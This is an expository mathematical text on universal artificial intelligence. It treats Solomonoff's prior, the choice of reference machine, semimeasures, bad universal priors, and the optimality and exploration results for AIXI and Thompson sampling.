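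Sunehag and Hutter point out that dropping any of the principles leaves the procedure not fully specified. Without rationality, an agent could submit the same very short program regardless of the rewards. Without indifference, it could start with any beliefs, and without time consistency, it could later act as if it had started with different ones. They treat computability as part of the task. Without it, there would be uncountably many sequences, and no agent could give each of them a positive weight.

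The first principle is meant to constrain only the agent's behaviour, so it concerns the agent's guess and not its view of the world. But an agent can make a computable guess about a sequence that no program produces, just as a forecaster can write a one-page forecast without thinking that a program produces the weather. The assumption that some program prints the sequence therefore comes from the description of the task, not from the principle.

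### From indifference to weights

Suppose a bet on an event with two possible outcomes pays $R_1$ for one and $R_2$ for the other. Sunehag and Hutter call an agent indifferent if it accepts the bet whenever $R_1 + R_2 > 0$. If the agent maximises expected utility, it therefore gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. For more than two outcomes, they represent each outcome by a string of symbols, its code word, and apply indifference to one symbol at a time.

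In their example, a closed box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. The first digit of the code is 0 for a vegetable and 1 for a fruit, and a second digit separates the fruits, so the carrot is 0, the apple 10 and the orange 11. Indifference about the first digit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2. Indifference about the second divides the other half equally, so the apple and the orange get 1/4 each. Every further digit halves the probability, so a code word of length $l$ has weight $2^{-l}$. If an outcome $a$ has several code words, we add their weights:

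$$w_a = \sum_{c \text{ codes for } a} 2^{-l(c)}.$$

No code word may be the beginning of another, because the outcomes exclude each other. This rule also ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

With an alphabet of three letters, one for each object, the same principle gives each object a probability of 1/3. The probability that the box contains a fruit is then 2/3 instead of 1/2.

A binary code can also give this second answer. Let 00 stand for the carrot, 01 for the apple and 10 for the orange, and let 11 mean "start again". The carrot then has the code words 00, 1100, 111100 and so on, with a total weight of $1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/3$. With a suitable code, indifference between 0 and 1 can produce any probabilities that a program can compute. The answer therefore depends on the code, and the principle doesn't specify which code to use.

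Sunehag and Hutter's informal statement of the principle is weaker still. If the agent's choice depends only on code word length, the apple and the orange must have equal weights because their code words are equally long, but the carrot could have any weight. The factor of one half per digit follows only if the agent is indifferent at every digit.

### What a universal machine settles

For sequences, the code words are programs that the reference machine decodes, so the formula above gives Solomonoff's prior. AIXI usually gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which counts only the shortest program for that environment. Sunehag and Hutter note that, for strings, this changes the weights by at most a constant factor.

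Using a universal machine narrows the choice of code. Such a machine can imitate any other computable code if we put a fixed interpreter in front of each code word. If the interpreter is $i$ bits long, each environment's universal weight is at least $2^{-i}$ times its weight under the other code. With a 20-bit interpreter, for example, it is at least about a millionth of that weight.

Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so their weights agree up to a constant factor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds this factor for weights normalized to sum to 1. If each environment's shortest programs on the two machines differ in length by at most $c$ bits, the normalized weights differ by a factor of at most $4^c$. One factor of $2^c$ comes from the original weight and the other from the normalizing sum. For $c = 100$, the bound is about $10^{60}$.

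An example by Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much the probabilities from two universal machines can differ. On a machine that most people would call natural, a string of a million random bits almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. We can build a second machine that prints this string when its program is 0 and, when the program begins with 1, runs the rest of it on the first machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2. It is obviously contrived, but the definition of universality does not exclude it.

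Evidence can overcome a constant factor. If one hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty and another gives it even odds, each observation doubles the first hypothesis's advantage, so 200 bits are enough to offset a factor of $4^{100}$. But an agent may have to make important choices before then. With the earlier policies A and B, the agent prefers A only if environment 1 has a weight of at least 9/19, so lowering this weight from 0.5 to 0.46 reverses its choice. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a result as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By that standard, the theory would make no prediction about the choice between A and B. For a universal agent, some machines have much worse consequences, as the next part of the argument about AIXI will show.

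### Attempts to choose the machine

Müller tried to remove the arbitrariness by assigning probabilities to the machines themselves. He reasoned that contrived machines should be hard to simulate. The natural machine above needs the whole million-bit string to simulate the contrived one, which can simulate the natural one with a single extra bit. So he considered a random walk over universal machines. Each step feeds one more bit to the current machine, and the resulting machine must again be universal. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, these would be natural weights for the machines.

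Müller proved that the walk among all machines does not settle into stable frequencies. There are sequences of machines in which each one leads almost certainly to a slightly modified copy of itself, so the walk can leave a machine and never return. Stable frequencies exist for some restricted sets of machines, but then one has to choose the set. Müller also argues that any method will leave some ambiguity, because exchanging two output strings wherever they occur gives another set of machines that is equally justified.

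Averaging over machines doesn't help either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted average of the priors of all universal machines, with positive and lower semicomputable weights, is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. A designer who is unsure which machine to use and averages over all of them has therefore still, in effect, chosen a single machine.

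One can also settle the matter by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it. Each person could still write programs in a preferred language, but the interpreter for it would count as part of that person's background information. This convention makes different people's results comparable and keeps the constants small, but it gives no reason to think an environment with a short program on the agreed machine is more likely to be the true one.

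### Deterministic programs and stochastic environments

The programs in Solomonoff's prior are deterministic, whereas AIXI's mixture ranges over stochastic environments. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that, for sequences, the two constructions give exactly the same set of priors. Earlier authors had shown only that they agree up to constant factors.

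In one direction, the proof regroups a sum. Every program that makes the universal machine $U$ print something has two parts: a code word $I(i)$, which tells $U$ to imitate machine $T_i$, and an input $p$ for that machine. The prior of a string $x$ is therefore

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-l(I(i))} \sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where a program again counts only if no shorter opening part of it already prints $x$. The inner sum is the probability that $T_i$ prints $x$ first when coin tosses supply its input. So the first part of the program selects an environment, and the rest supplies that environment's random numbers.

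Suppose, for example, that $T_i$ copies its input and has a code word of 10 bits. There are $2^n$ programs that consist of this code word and $n$ further bits. Each has weight $2^{-10-n}$ and prints a different string of $n$ bits. Together they give the distribution of fair coin flips, with a prior weight of $2^{-10}$. By a known theorem, the machines $T_i$ produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure in this way, if we ignore the value for the empty string.

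Conversely, any mixture of these semimeasures with positive, lower semicomputable weights $w_i$ is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. To build the machine, we give each environment a set of code words whose total weight is $w_i$, just as the carrot got 1/3 from 00, 1100 and so on. The machine reads a code word and then imitates the corresponding $T_i$. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, noticed that this machine also has to be shown to be universal, since a list of machines that produces every semimeasure might leave out some machines. He repaired the proof by putting a universal machine into the list at a place where it gives the right probabilities.

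This second direction means that the indifference principle barely constrains the prior. For any positive, lower semicomputable weights a designer prefers, there is a universal machine for which the resulting prior follows from indifference between the bits 0 and 1.

Sterkenburg showed that even the fair coin is unnecessary. Suppose the digits of the program come from a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. This usually changes the prior for a given machine, but the set of priors across all universal machines stays the same. The same is true of any computable source of digits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, if we exclude machines with code words that the source can never produce. People often defend Solomonoff's prior by appealing to indifference, or to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Sterkenburg concludes that both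 defences lose force to the extent that they rely on the fair coin, because it is only one way of defining the same set of priors.

The weights over stochastic environments aren't unique either. As in the earlier example with a coin tossed at the start, we can divide the weight of a mixture among its members without changing any prediction. Sterkenburg used this to rewrite every universal mixture with weights that are at least a constant times $2^{-K}$. Hutter had argued that the weights $2^{-K}$ are the best choice because no other lower semicomputable weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. Since every universal mixture has a version with this property, his argument is no reason to prefer one of them over another.

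Sunehag and Hutter conclude from the equivalence that believing in computable deterministic environments amounts to believing in a much larger class of stochastic ones. This conclusion needs a qualification that affects the betting theorems. In the copying example, no finite program prints an endless random sequence, because the coin tosses have to continue forever. A fair coin produces a computable sequence with probability zero, since the computable sequences can be listed and each has probability zero. An agent whose weights on a list of computable sequences add up to 1 is therefore certain that the sequence is computable, while an agent with Solomonoff's prior is not. Deriving Solomonoff's prior from bets on a countable class requires listing the stochastic environments and assuming, as before, that the agent values known chances at their mean.

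Wood and colleagues also dealt only with sequences. For environments that respond to actions, Wyeth and Hutter state in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the sum over programs equals the mixture up to a constant factor.

### When the output stops

Solomonoff's prior is only a semimeasure because some programs stop printing. Wood and colleagues show that some of its probability goes missing after every string. For any program whose output begins with an $n$-bit string $x$, there is a longer program that runs it until it has printed $n$ bits and then stops. The extra length is a fixed number of bits plus a description of $n$, the shortest of which has $K(n)$ bits. The missing share of the probability of $x$ is therefore at least $c\,2^{-K(n)}$, for some constant $c > 0$. This lower bound is larger when $n$ is a million than for most numbers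 of a similar size, because "a million" has a short description.

The betting theorems, by contrast, give probabilities that add up to 1. The shortfall here arises because, within an environment, the next percept may never come. It can occur even when every environment has its proper weight, so it differs from the unattached belief of an agent that follows a Banach limit, which concerns which environment the agent is in.

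One remedy is to add "the history ends here" to the list of outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that if the semimeasure gives the empty history a value of 1, exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite histories fits it. Under this measure, the probability that the history ends at $x$ equals the amount missing at $x$. The four axioms can then apply as before, but the agent needs a utility for every history that ends.

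In some of the environments AIXI considers, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's probability of death. AIXI's usual formula counts only the rewards received before death, and the paper proves that for such an agent death is equivalent to a state with a reward of 0 forever. It also shows that if the rewards lie between −1 and 0, an agent that knows its environment will seek death, since no other outcome is better than 0.

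Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation, in which a missing amount means that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The agent then knows nothing about how to distribute that amount over the possible continuations. Its beliefs correspond to a *credal set*, which contains every probability that gives each event at least as much as the semimeasure does. To value a policy, they use the *Choquet integral*. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative and a semimeasure $\nu$, it is

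$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db.$$

For each level $b$, we take the value $\nu$ assigns to the set of infinite histories with utility at least $b$, then add up these values over all levels. For bounded utilities, the result equals the lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the credal set.

Suppose every complete history has a utility of either 0.2 or 1. The semimeasure gives 0.3 to the first kind and 0.5 to the second, and the remaining 0.2 is missing from the start. If the missing 0.2 is treated as death, with utility 0, the value is $0.3\cdot 0.2 + 0.5\cdot 1 = 0.56$. The Choquet integral counts utility up to 0.2 in full, because every history has at least that much, and this contributes 0.2. It weights the utility between 0.2 and 1 by 0.5, which contributes $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$. The total is 0.60, the same as if the missing 0.2 all went to the worse kind of history.

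The interpretation can also change what the agent does. In an example of Wyeth and Hutter's, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 has value 1. If the interaction ending is treated as death, with a reward of 0 at every missing step, always taking action 2 has value $2(1/4 + 1/16 + \dots) = 2/3$, and the agent should choose action 1. The Choquet integral instead gives every missing step the lowest possible reward, which is 1 here. This adds $\sum_t 2^{-t}(1 - 2^{-t}) = 2/3$ to the value of action 2, raising it to 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

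The table adds two further treatments, which rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 or assume the best possible continuation.

| Treatment of the missing amount | Value with 0.2 missing | Always taking action 2 (action 1 is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.56 | 2/3 |
| Worst case (Choquet integral) | 0.60 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling the rest | 0.70 | 2 |
| Best case | 0.76 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two treatments agree and give AIXI's standard value if there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, the same as in death.

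If we subtract 1 from both rewards in the example, making them 0 and 1, this condition holds, and both treatments give action 2 a value of 1/3 and action 1 a value of 0. The agent that treats a missing amount as death switches to the risky action, although we only moved the zero of the reward scale. Under the Choquet integral, moving the zero never changes the ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the zero of the utility scale, so a designer who chooses the death interpretation has to decide separately how good or bad death is for the agent.

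### Computing the value and keeping the axioms

The Choquet integral has an advantage in computability. If the utility function is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, and the environment is also lower semicomputable, a program can print rising estimates that converge to the value of the best policy. The program gradually finds more of each history's probability. It values whatever it hasn't yet found at the worst case, so finding more can't lower the estimate. In the example with 0.2 missing, a program that has found 0.1 for the worse histories and 0.3 for the better ones would estimate $0.2 + 0.8\cdot 0.3 = 0.44$, and its later estimates would rise towards 0.60.

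This argument fails if death is worth 0 and some rewards are negative, because newly discovered probability may then lower the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter show that the value is then not lower semicomputable in general. They add that existing approximations to AIXI need only a weaker kind of computability, so the practical gain is limited. Rising estimates also don't show which of two policies is better, since the policy with the lower estimate may still overtake the other.

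An agent that uses the Choquet integral gives up part of the classical theory. With one fixed utility function, it still acts like an expected utility maximiser that values each ended history at its worst continuation, but which continuation is worst depends on the bet. In the example with 0.2 missing, suppose the agent can buy or sell, for 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if the history is of the better kind. The probability of the better kind could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, so in the worst case buying is worth $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$ and selling is worth $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$. The agent refuses to do either, so its preferences can't satisfy both completeness and symmetry.

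Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing amounts match an agent's real chances of death. They admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a justified way to rescale instead. Solomonoff's method rescales at every step, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1.

Their paper on embeddedness describes a case where rescaling helps. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, and an adversary chooses the other bits. For some choices, a predictor with the unscaled universal prior never becomes reliably confident about the copies. With the rescaled prior, the probability it assigns to the correct copy tends to 1. Wyeth and Hutter state this result for deterministic patterns and doubt that it extends to stochastic ones. Rescaling can hurt in the example with the two actions, because it makes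 the agent ignore the chance that the interaction will end. If the interaction can end, the agent will take action 2 every time and can expect only one reward before the end.

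## What does having a prior guarantee about how a universal agent behaves?

A designer can give every environment a positive weight without knowing which one is true. Theorem 30 in Sunehag and Hutter's first paper gives a condition under which the agent will eventually do well in the true environment.

The theorem concerns a policy's *skill*, $W_{\nu,k}^{\pi} = V_{\nu,k}^{\pi}/V_{\nu,k}^{*}$, which is the share of the best remaining reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\nu$ from step $k$ onwards. Their agent starts with a positive weight $p_{\nu,0}$ for every environment. At each step $k$ it conditions on its history, which turns the weights into $p_{\nu,k}$, and maximises its expected skill. Now suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that the skill of $\pi_k$ tends to 1 in every environment that remains consistent with the history. According to the theorem, the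 agent's own skill in the true environment $\mu$ then tends to 1 as well. The proof has four steps:

1. Let $\Delta_{\nu,k}$ be the amount by which the skill of $\pi_k$ in $\nu$ falls short of 1. It tends to 0 for each $\nu$ and never exceeds 1. Since finitely many environments always hold nearly all the weight, the expected shortfall $\sum_\nu p_{\nu,k}\Delta_{\nu,k}$ also tends to 0.
2. The agent maximises expected skill, so its own expected shortfall is no larger than that of $\pi_k$.
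3. The true environment contributes one term to the agent's expected shortfall, and the other terms aren't negative. So $p_{\mu,k}$ times the agent's shortfall in $\mu$ tends to 0.
4. The history never refutes $\mu$, so $p_{\mu,k}$ never falls below $p_{\mu,0}$. The shortfall in $\mu$ itself must therefore tend to 0.

The second step assumes that the agent carries out the plan it makes at step $k$, but the agent makes a new plan at every step. Suppose an environment gives a reward of $2^{-t}$ at step $t$ whatever the agent does, plus 1 the first time it presses a button. Without discounting, pressing the button at the next step is as good as pressing it now, so "wait now, press at the next step" is always among the best plans. An agent that always picks this plan never presses the button. Each of its plans has skill 1, but the skill of its actual behaviour tends to 0. The theorem, read literally,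 is therefore true of the agent's plans but can be false of its behaviour.

Sunehag and Hutter modelled their proof on an earlier theorem of Hutter's, which avoids this problem. That theorem uses discounted values and divides them by the same factor in every environment, so the best plan at one step is still a best plan at the next. From here on, values are discounted this way and lie between 0 and 1.

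### What the condition demands

The same policy has to be nearly optimal in all the remaining environments. Suppose an agent has two levers. Lever 1 gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Lever 2 always gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. The agent assigns A a weight of 0.05 and uses a discount factor of 0.9.

Pulling lever 1 forever is worth 0.5. Trying lever 2 once and then always pulling the better lever is worth 1 in A and $0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.45$ in B, so its expected value is $0.05 + 0.95 \cdot 0.45 = 0.4775$. The agent therefore pulls lever 1. This teaches it nothing about lever 2, so it faces the same choice at every step and always pulls lever 1. If it is in A, it gets half the reward it could.

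Both environments have positive weight here, so the other condition must fail. The agent loses a tenth of the best value in B if it tries lever 2, and half of the best value in A if it never tries it. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) makes the general point that a Bayesian agent can miss the best behaviour even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight.

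A more patient agent would meet the condition. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the present step always accounts for a tenth of the total value. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) mention the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the present step's share is about $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. A single trial then sacrifices a smaller and smaller share of the total value, and our agent tries lever 2 after about a hundred steps.

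Hutter proved a general result of this kind for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. A Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in them if its *effective horizon*, the number of steps ahead that account for nearly all of the discounted value, grows without limit. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI with a universal prior, because no policies $\pi_k$ of the required kind exist for the class of all computable environments.

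Even there, positive weights guarantee that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value as it follows that policy. The agent with the two levers correctly expects 0.5 from lever 1, but it may be wrong forever about the lever it never pulls.

### A universal prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far a universal prior can lead an agent astray. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and a small threshold $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. After the first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new prior is

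$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It is still universal, because $\xi$ gives every environment a positive weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so departing is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ is worth the same in $\nu$ as in $\xi$. So as long as $\pi$'s future value in $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes.

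Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent expects any departure from this policy to be worth less than 0.01. It therefore sticks to the policy and earns about 1/3 per step, although it would earn about 1/2 by guessing at random. Only an agent that cares solely about the next reward is immune, because a later punishment can't deter it.

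Evidence can usually overcome the constant factor between two reference machines, and here that factor is small in one direction. Leike and Hutter estimate that simulating the original machine on the new one takes about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But the agent would have to depart from $\pi$ to get that evidence, and under its prior, departing has lower expected value than following $\pi$.

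Leike later adapted the construction to work even when the mixture isn't in the class. He paired each environment with a copy that punishes departures from $\pi$ and gave the copy a much larger weight.

If the agent cares only about its first $m$ steps, there is a universal prior under which all policies are equally good. Leike and Hutter build a machine that uses the first $m$ bits of its program to scramble the agent's $m$ actions before passing them on. Since every scrambling pattern has the same weight, the probabilities of the percepts don't depend on the agent's actions.

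These results also affect a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to measure an agent's intelligence by its value under a universal mixture. For some universal mixtures, an agent that does nothing scores as close as we like to the maximum. For others, AIXI with a different universal prior scores close to the minimum.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any choice of universal Turing machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

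Suppose a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment. Then the two policies choose different actions after some history that both can produce. We can construct an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment. The constructed environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

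For example, let $\pi$ never open a certain door, and let a rival policy open it at step 10. In one computable environment, everything is the same for both policies until then, but opening the door at step 10 leads to hell and leaving it shut leads to heaven. Nothing the agent has seen by step 10 rules out this environment.

The four axioms, even together with a universal prior, therefore hardly constrain what an agent does in a single task. An agent that does nothing for years while it earns a small reward may be maximising expected utility under a universal prior. The axioms start to constrain behaviour when we change the rewards and the same agent chooses again. Suppose doing nothing earns 0.3 per step, and we replace every reward $r$ by $1-r$. Under the prior $\xi'$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a departure from $\pi$ now leads to a reward of 1 forever in $\nu$, so it is worth at least $1/1.01$,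 or about 0.99. Doing nothing forever is worth only 0.7. An agent with this prior must therefore depart at some point, and an agent that never does must have had a different prior.

### Learning to act optimally in the limit

One could instead ask that an agent eventually act optimally in every environment of the class, whatever its prior. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the difference between the best attainable value and its own value tends to zero, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over time tends to zero. Both values are measured from the situation the agent has got itself into.

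Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't keep making long runs of "down", so after some step $T$ all its runs are shorter than some length $h$. Now consider a second environment that is the same except that once the agent takes "down" $h$ times in a row after $T$, every later "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent sees nothing different in this environment, so it never makes the run, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value.

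The designer can avoid this trap by randomizing the agent's choices. Suppose the necessary run has length $h$, and the agent takes "down" at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/h}$, independently of its previous actions. At any moment it is unlikely to lose much in the near future. But the chance of a full run is about $1/t$, and these chances add up to infinity, so the agent makes infinitely many such runs. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments as long as its horizon is bounded. The paper tentatively suggests that no agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon.

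Weak optimality lets an agent explore forever as long as it does so more and more rarely. Lattimore and Hutter constructed such an agent for a constant discount factor. It usually acts as if it were in the first environment in the list that fits its history, but at step $n$ it starts a burst of about $\log n$ random actions with probability $1/n$. The bursts eventually exceed any fixed horizon, so the agent will at some point try whatever sequence of actions would expose an error in its model that significantly reduces its reward. The share of time it spends on bursts still tends to zero.

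No such agent exists for the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Finding a hidden reward may then require exploring from step $t$ to step $2t$, and doing this repeatedly lowers the average too much. Patience helped the agent with the two levers, where one trial was enough, but in the class of all computable environments a more patient agent may have to explore for much longer. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, since a program can compute the policy's next action and reward only the other one.

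AIXI isn't weakly optimal either. Orseau (2010) proved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to every fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, like our agent with the two levers. A designer can't solve this by choosing better weights, because in the class of all computable environments every choice of weights leaves some environment where the agent stops exploring too soon.

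### Why Thompson sampling does better in the limit

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a different way to use a prior. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that, in any countable class that contains the true environment, this agent is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, which means that the expected difference between the best value and its own tends to zero.

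In the lever example, the agent draws environment A with probability 0.05, so it tries lever 2 after 20 draws on average. The probability of drawing A can't fall until the agent tries lever 2, because pulling lever 1 provides no evidence against A.

In the general proof, the agent's weights converge, and with probability 1 the weight of the true environment doesn't tend to zero. The agent's predictions about the results of its behaviour also become accurate. Any other environment that keeps a substantial weight must then agree almost exactly with the true one under every policy that the agent has a fair chance of following. These policies include the best policy for each of the two environments. So if the agent draws the other environment, the policy it follows does nearly as well in the true environment as the best policy there.

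According to *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017), a Bayesian agent such as AIXI averages over environments and picks the best policy for the average, whereas Thompson sampling averages over policies, each of which is best in one environment. Thompson sampling therefore often takes actions that are suboptimal by the agent's own probabilities. In the lever example, the agent makes a trial even though a one-step trial already lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0.4775.

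The loss can be much larger. Leike and colleagues consider $n+1$ levers, of which the first gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown lever gives 1, and the others give nothing. Let $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with a discount factor of 0.9. A Bayesian agent pulls the first lever forever and gets 0.01 less per step than it would from the best lever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about 50 useless levers on average before it finds the best one. Even if it draws a new environment after every failure, it needs about 5,000 further steps to make up the loss. With this discount factor, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards that far ahead.

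Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because the agent can keep making mistakes. In another example from Leike and colleagues, the agent must give up some reward to check whether a better path has opened, and in each environment the path opens at a different step or never. If it never opens, the agent still checks infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is at least 0.045 below the optimal value each time it is halfway through a check. The probability that it is checking at any given step tends to zero, which is enough for optimality in mean.

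Leike and colleagues also consider *regret*, the total undiscounted reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. They prove that if the environment is *recoverable* and the discount function meets some conditions, regret per step tends to zero for any agent that is optimal in mean. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has acted badly for a long time can regain nearly all of the attainable value by switching to the best policy. Recoverability is a strong condition if the discount factor is constant, because the agent then has to recover faster and faster as time passes.

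### When mistakes are irreversible

Many computable environments aren't recoverable, and no agent can guarantee good results in all of them. In the heaven and hell example, each first action leads to hell in one of the two environments. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin can expect half of the best value in each environment, and no policy can guarantee more. AIXI's lack of a guarantee in such environments is therefore no reason to prefer another agent.

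Asymptotic optimality doesn't help, because it measures the agent's value from its current situation. Once an agent is in hell, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal. To be optimal in every environment, it must also explore places that are probably traps, in case one of them contains a large reward. Leike and colleagues conclude informally in their later paper that in general an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. A Bayesian agent that stops exploring to avoid a possible trap may be acting sensibly. Orseau says in the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal in a certain sense but is "still the most rational one".

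This defence works well against the demand for optimality in the limit, but it doesn't justify any particular prior. The agent that does nothing under $\xi'$ also stops exploring to avoid a possible trap, even though it never had evidence of one. Its caution is correct given its prior weights, so a critic has to object to the weights.

We can work out how much a prior guarantees from the start. Let the true environment have weight $w$, and compare the agent with the best policy for that environment. The agent has the highest expected value, so whatever it loses in the true environment it must expect to make up in the others. Their total weight is at most $1-w$, and it can gain at most 1 in each. Its loss in the true environment is therefore at most

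$$\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

For $w = 0.9$, this is about 0.11. For $w = 1/2$ or less, the bound is 1 or more, and the agent may lose everything. This happens in the heaven and hell example if the agent gives the true environment a weight of 0.45 and the other 0.55. Under a universal prior, even an environment whose shortest program is only 10 bits long has a weight on the order of a thousandth, so for nearly all environments the bound guarantees nothing at the start.

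## What if the agent cannot or should not satisfy the axioms?

The representation theorem applies only to agents that can decide whether to accept each possible bet. A computer program can satisfy the axioms, but it then can't be universal, because it can't give positive weight to every computable environment.

### Why no program can have a universal prior

Suppose a program reads a sequence of bits and evaluates every bet on it whose payoffs are fractions, and its answers satisfy the four axioms. These answers imply a probability $\rho(x)$ that the sequence begins with the string $x$. As with the home win, we can find $\rho(x)$ by offering tickets on $x$ at different prices. If we halve the remaining price range each time, twenty answers give us $\rho(x)$ to within a millionth. A second program could run this search, so the probabilities are computable.

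We can now construct a sequence $z$ that the program predicts as badly as possible. At each step, we offer it a bet that wins 1 if the next bit is 1, loses 1 if the next bit is 0, and is void if the sequence did not begin with the bits we have chosen so far. If the program accepts, we make the next bit 0. If it refuses, we make the next bit 1. The bit we choose is never the more probable one, so each step at least halves the probability of the string:

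$$\rho(z_1 \dots z_t) \le 2^{-t}.$$

The sequence $z$ is computable, because a short program can print it by calling the first program. If the agent gave weight $w > 0$ to the environment that prints $z$, then $\rho(z_1\dots z_t)$ could never fall below $w$, so the agent must give this environment weight zero. Sunehag and Hutter call a decision maker *universal* for a class if its probability for the observations stays above some positive constant on every sequence that the class can produce. No program is universal for the computable sequences. Leike uses the same argument to show that Solomonoff's prior is not computable.

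The sequence $z$ can be very simple. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of bits so far and $k$ is the number of 1s among them. If a program uses this rule and accepts even bets, $z$ is 0101010101…, and the program assigns the first ten bits a probability of 1/2772, below their probability of 1/1024 under a fair coin. A designer could add the alternating sequence to the program's hypotheses, but the improved program would have a different $z$.

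She can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller class. For example, she can list all programs and, if one takes more than a million steps to produce a bit, replace that bit and all later ones with zeros. A program can compute the mixture of these sequences with weights $2^{-k}$ to any accuracy, since the sequences after the $n$-th have a total weight of only $2^{-n}$. The mixture's $z$ lies outside the class, so every program that prints it needs more than a million steps for some bit. The program that computes the mixture may still run forever when evaluating a bet with an expected value of exactly zero, because no finite number of decimals shows that the rest are zeros.

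### How uncomputable AIXI is

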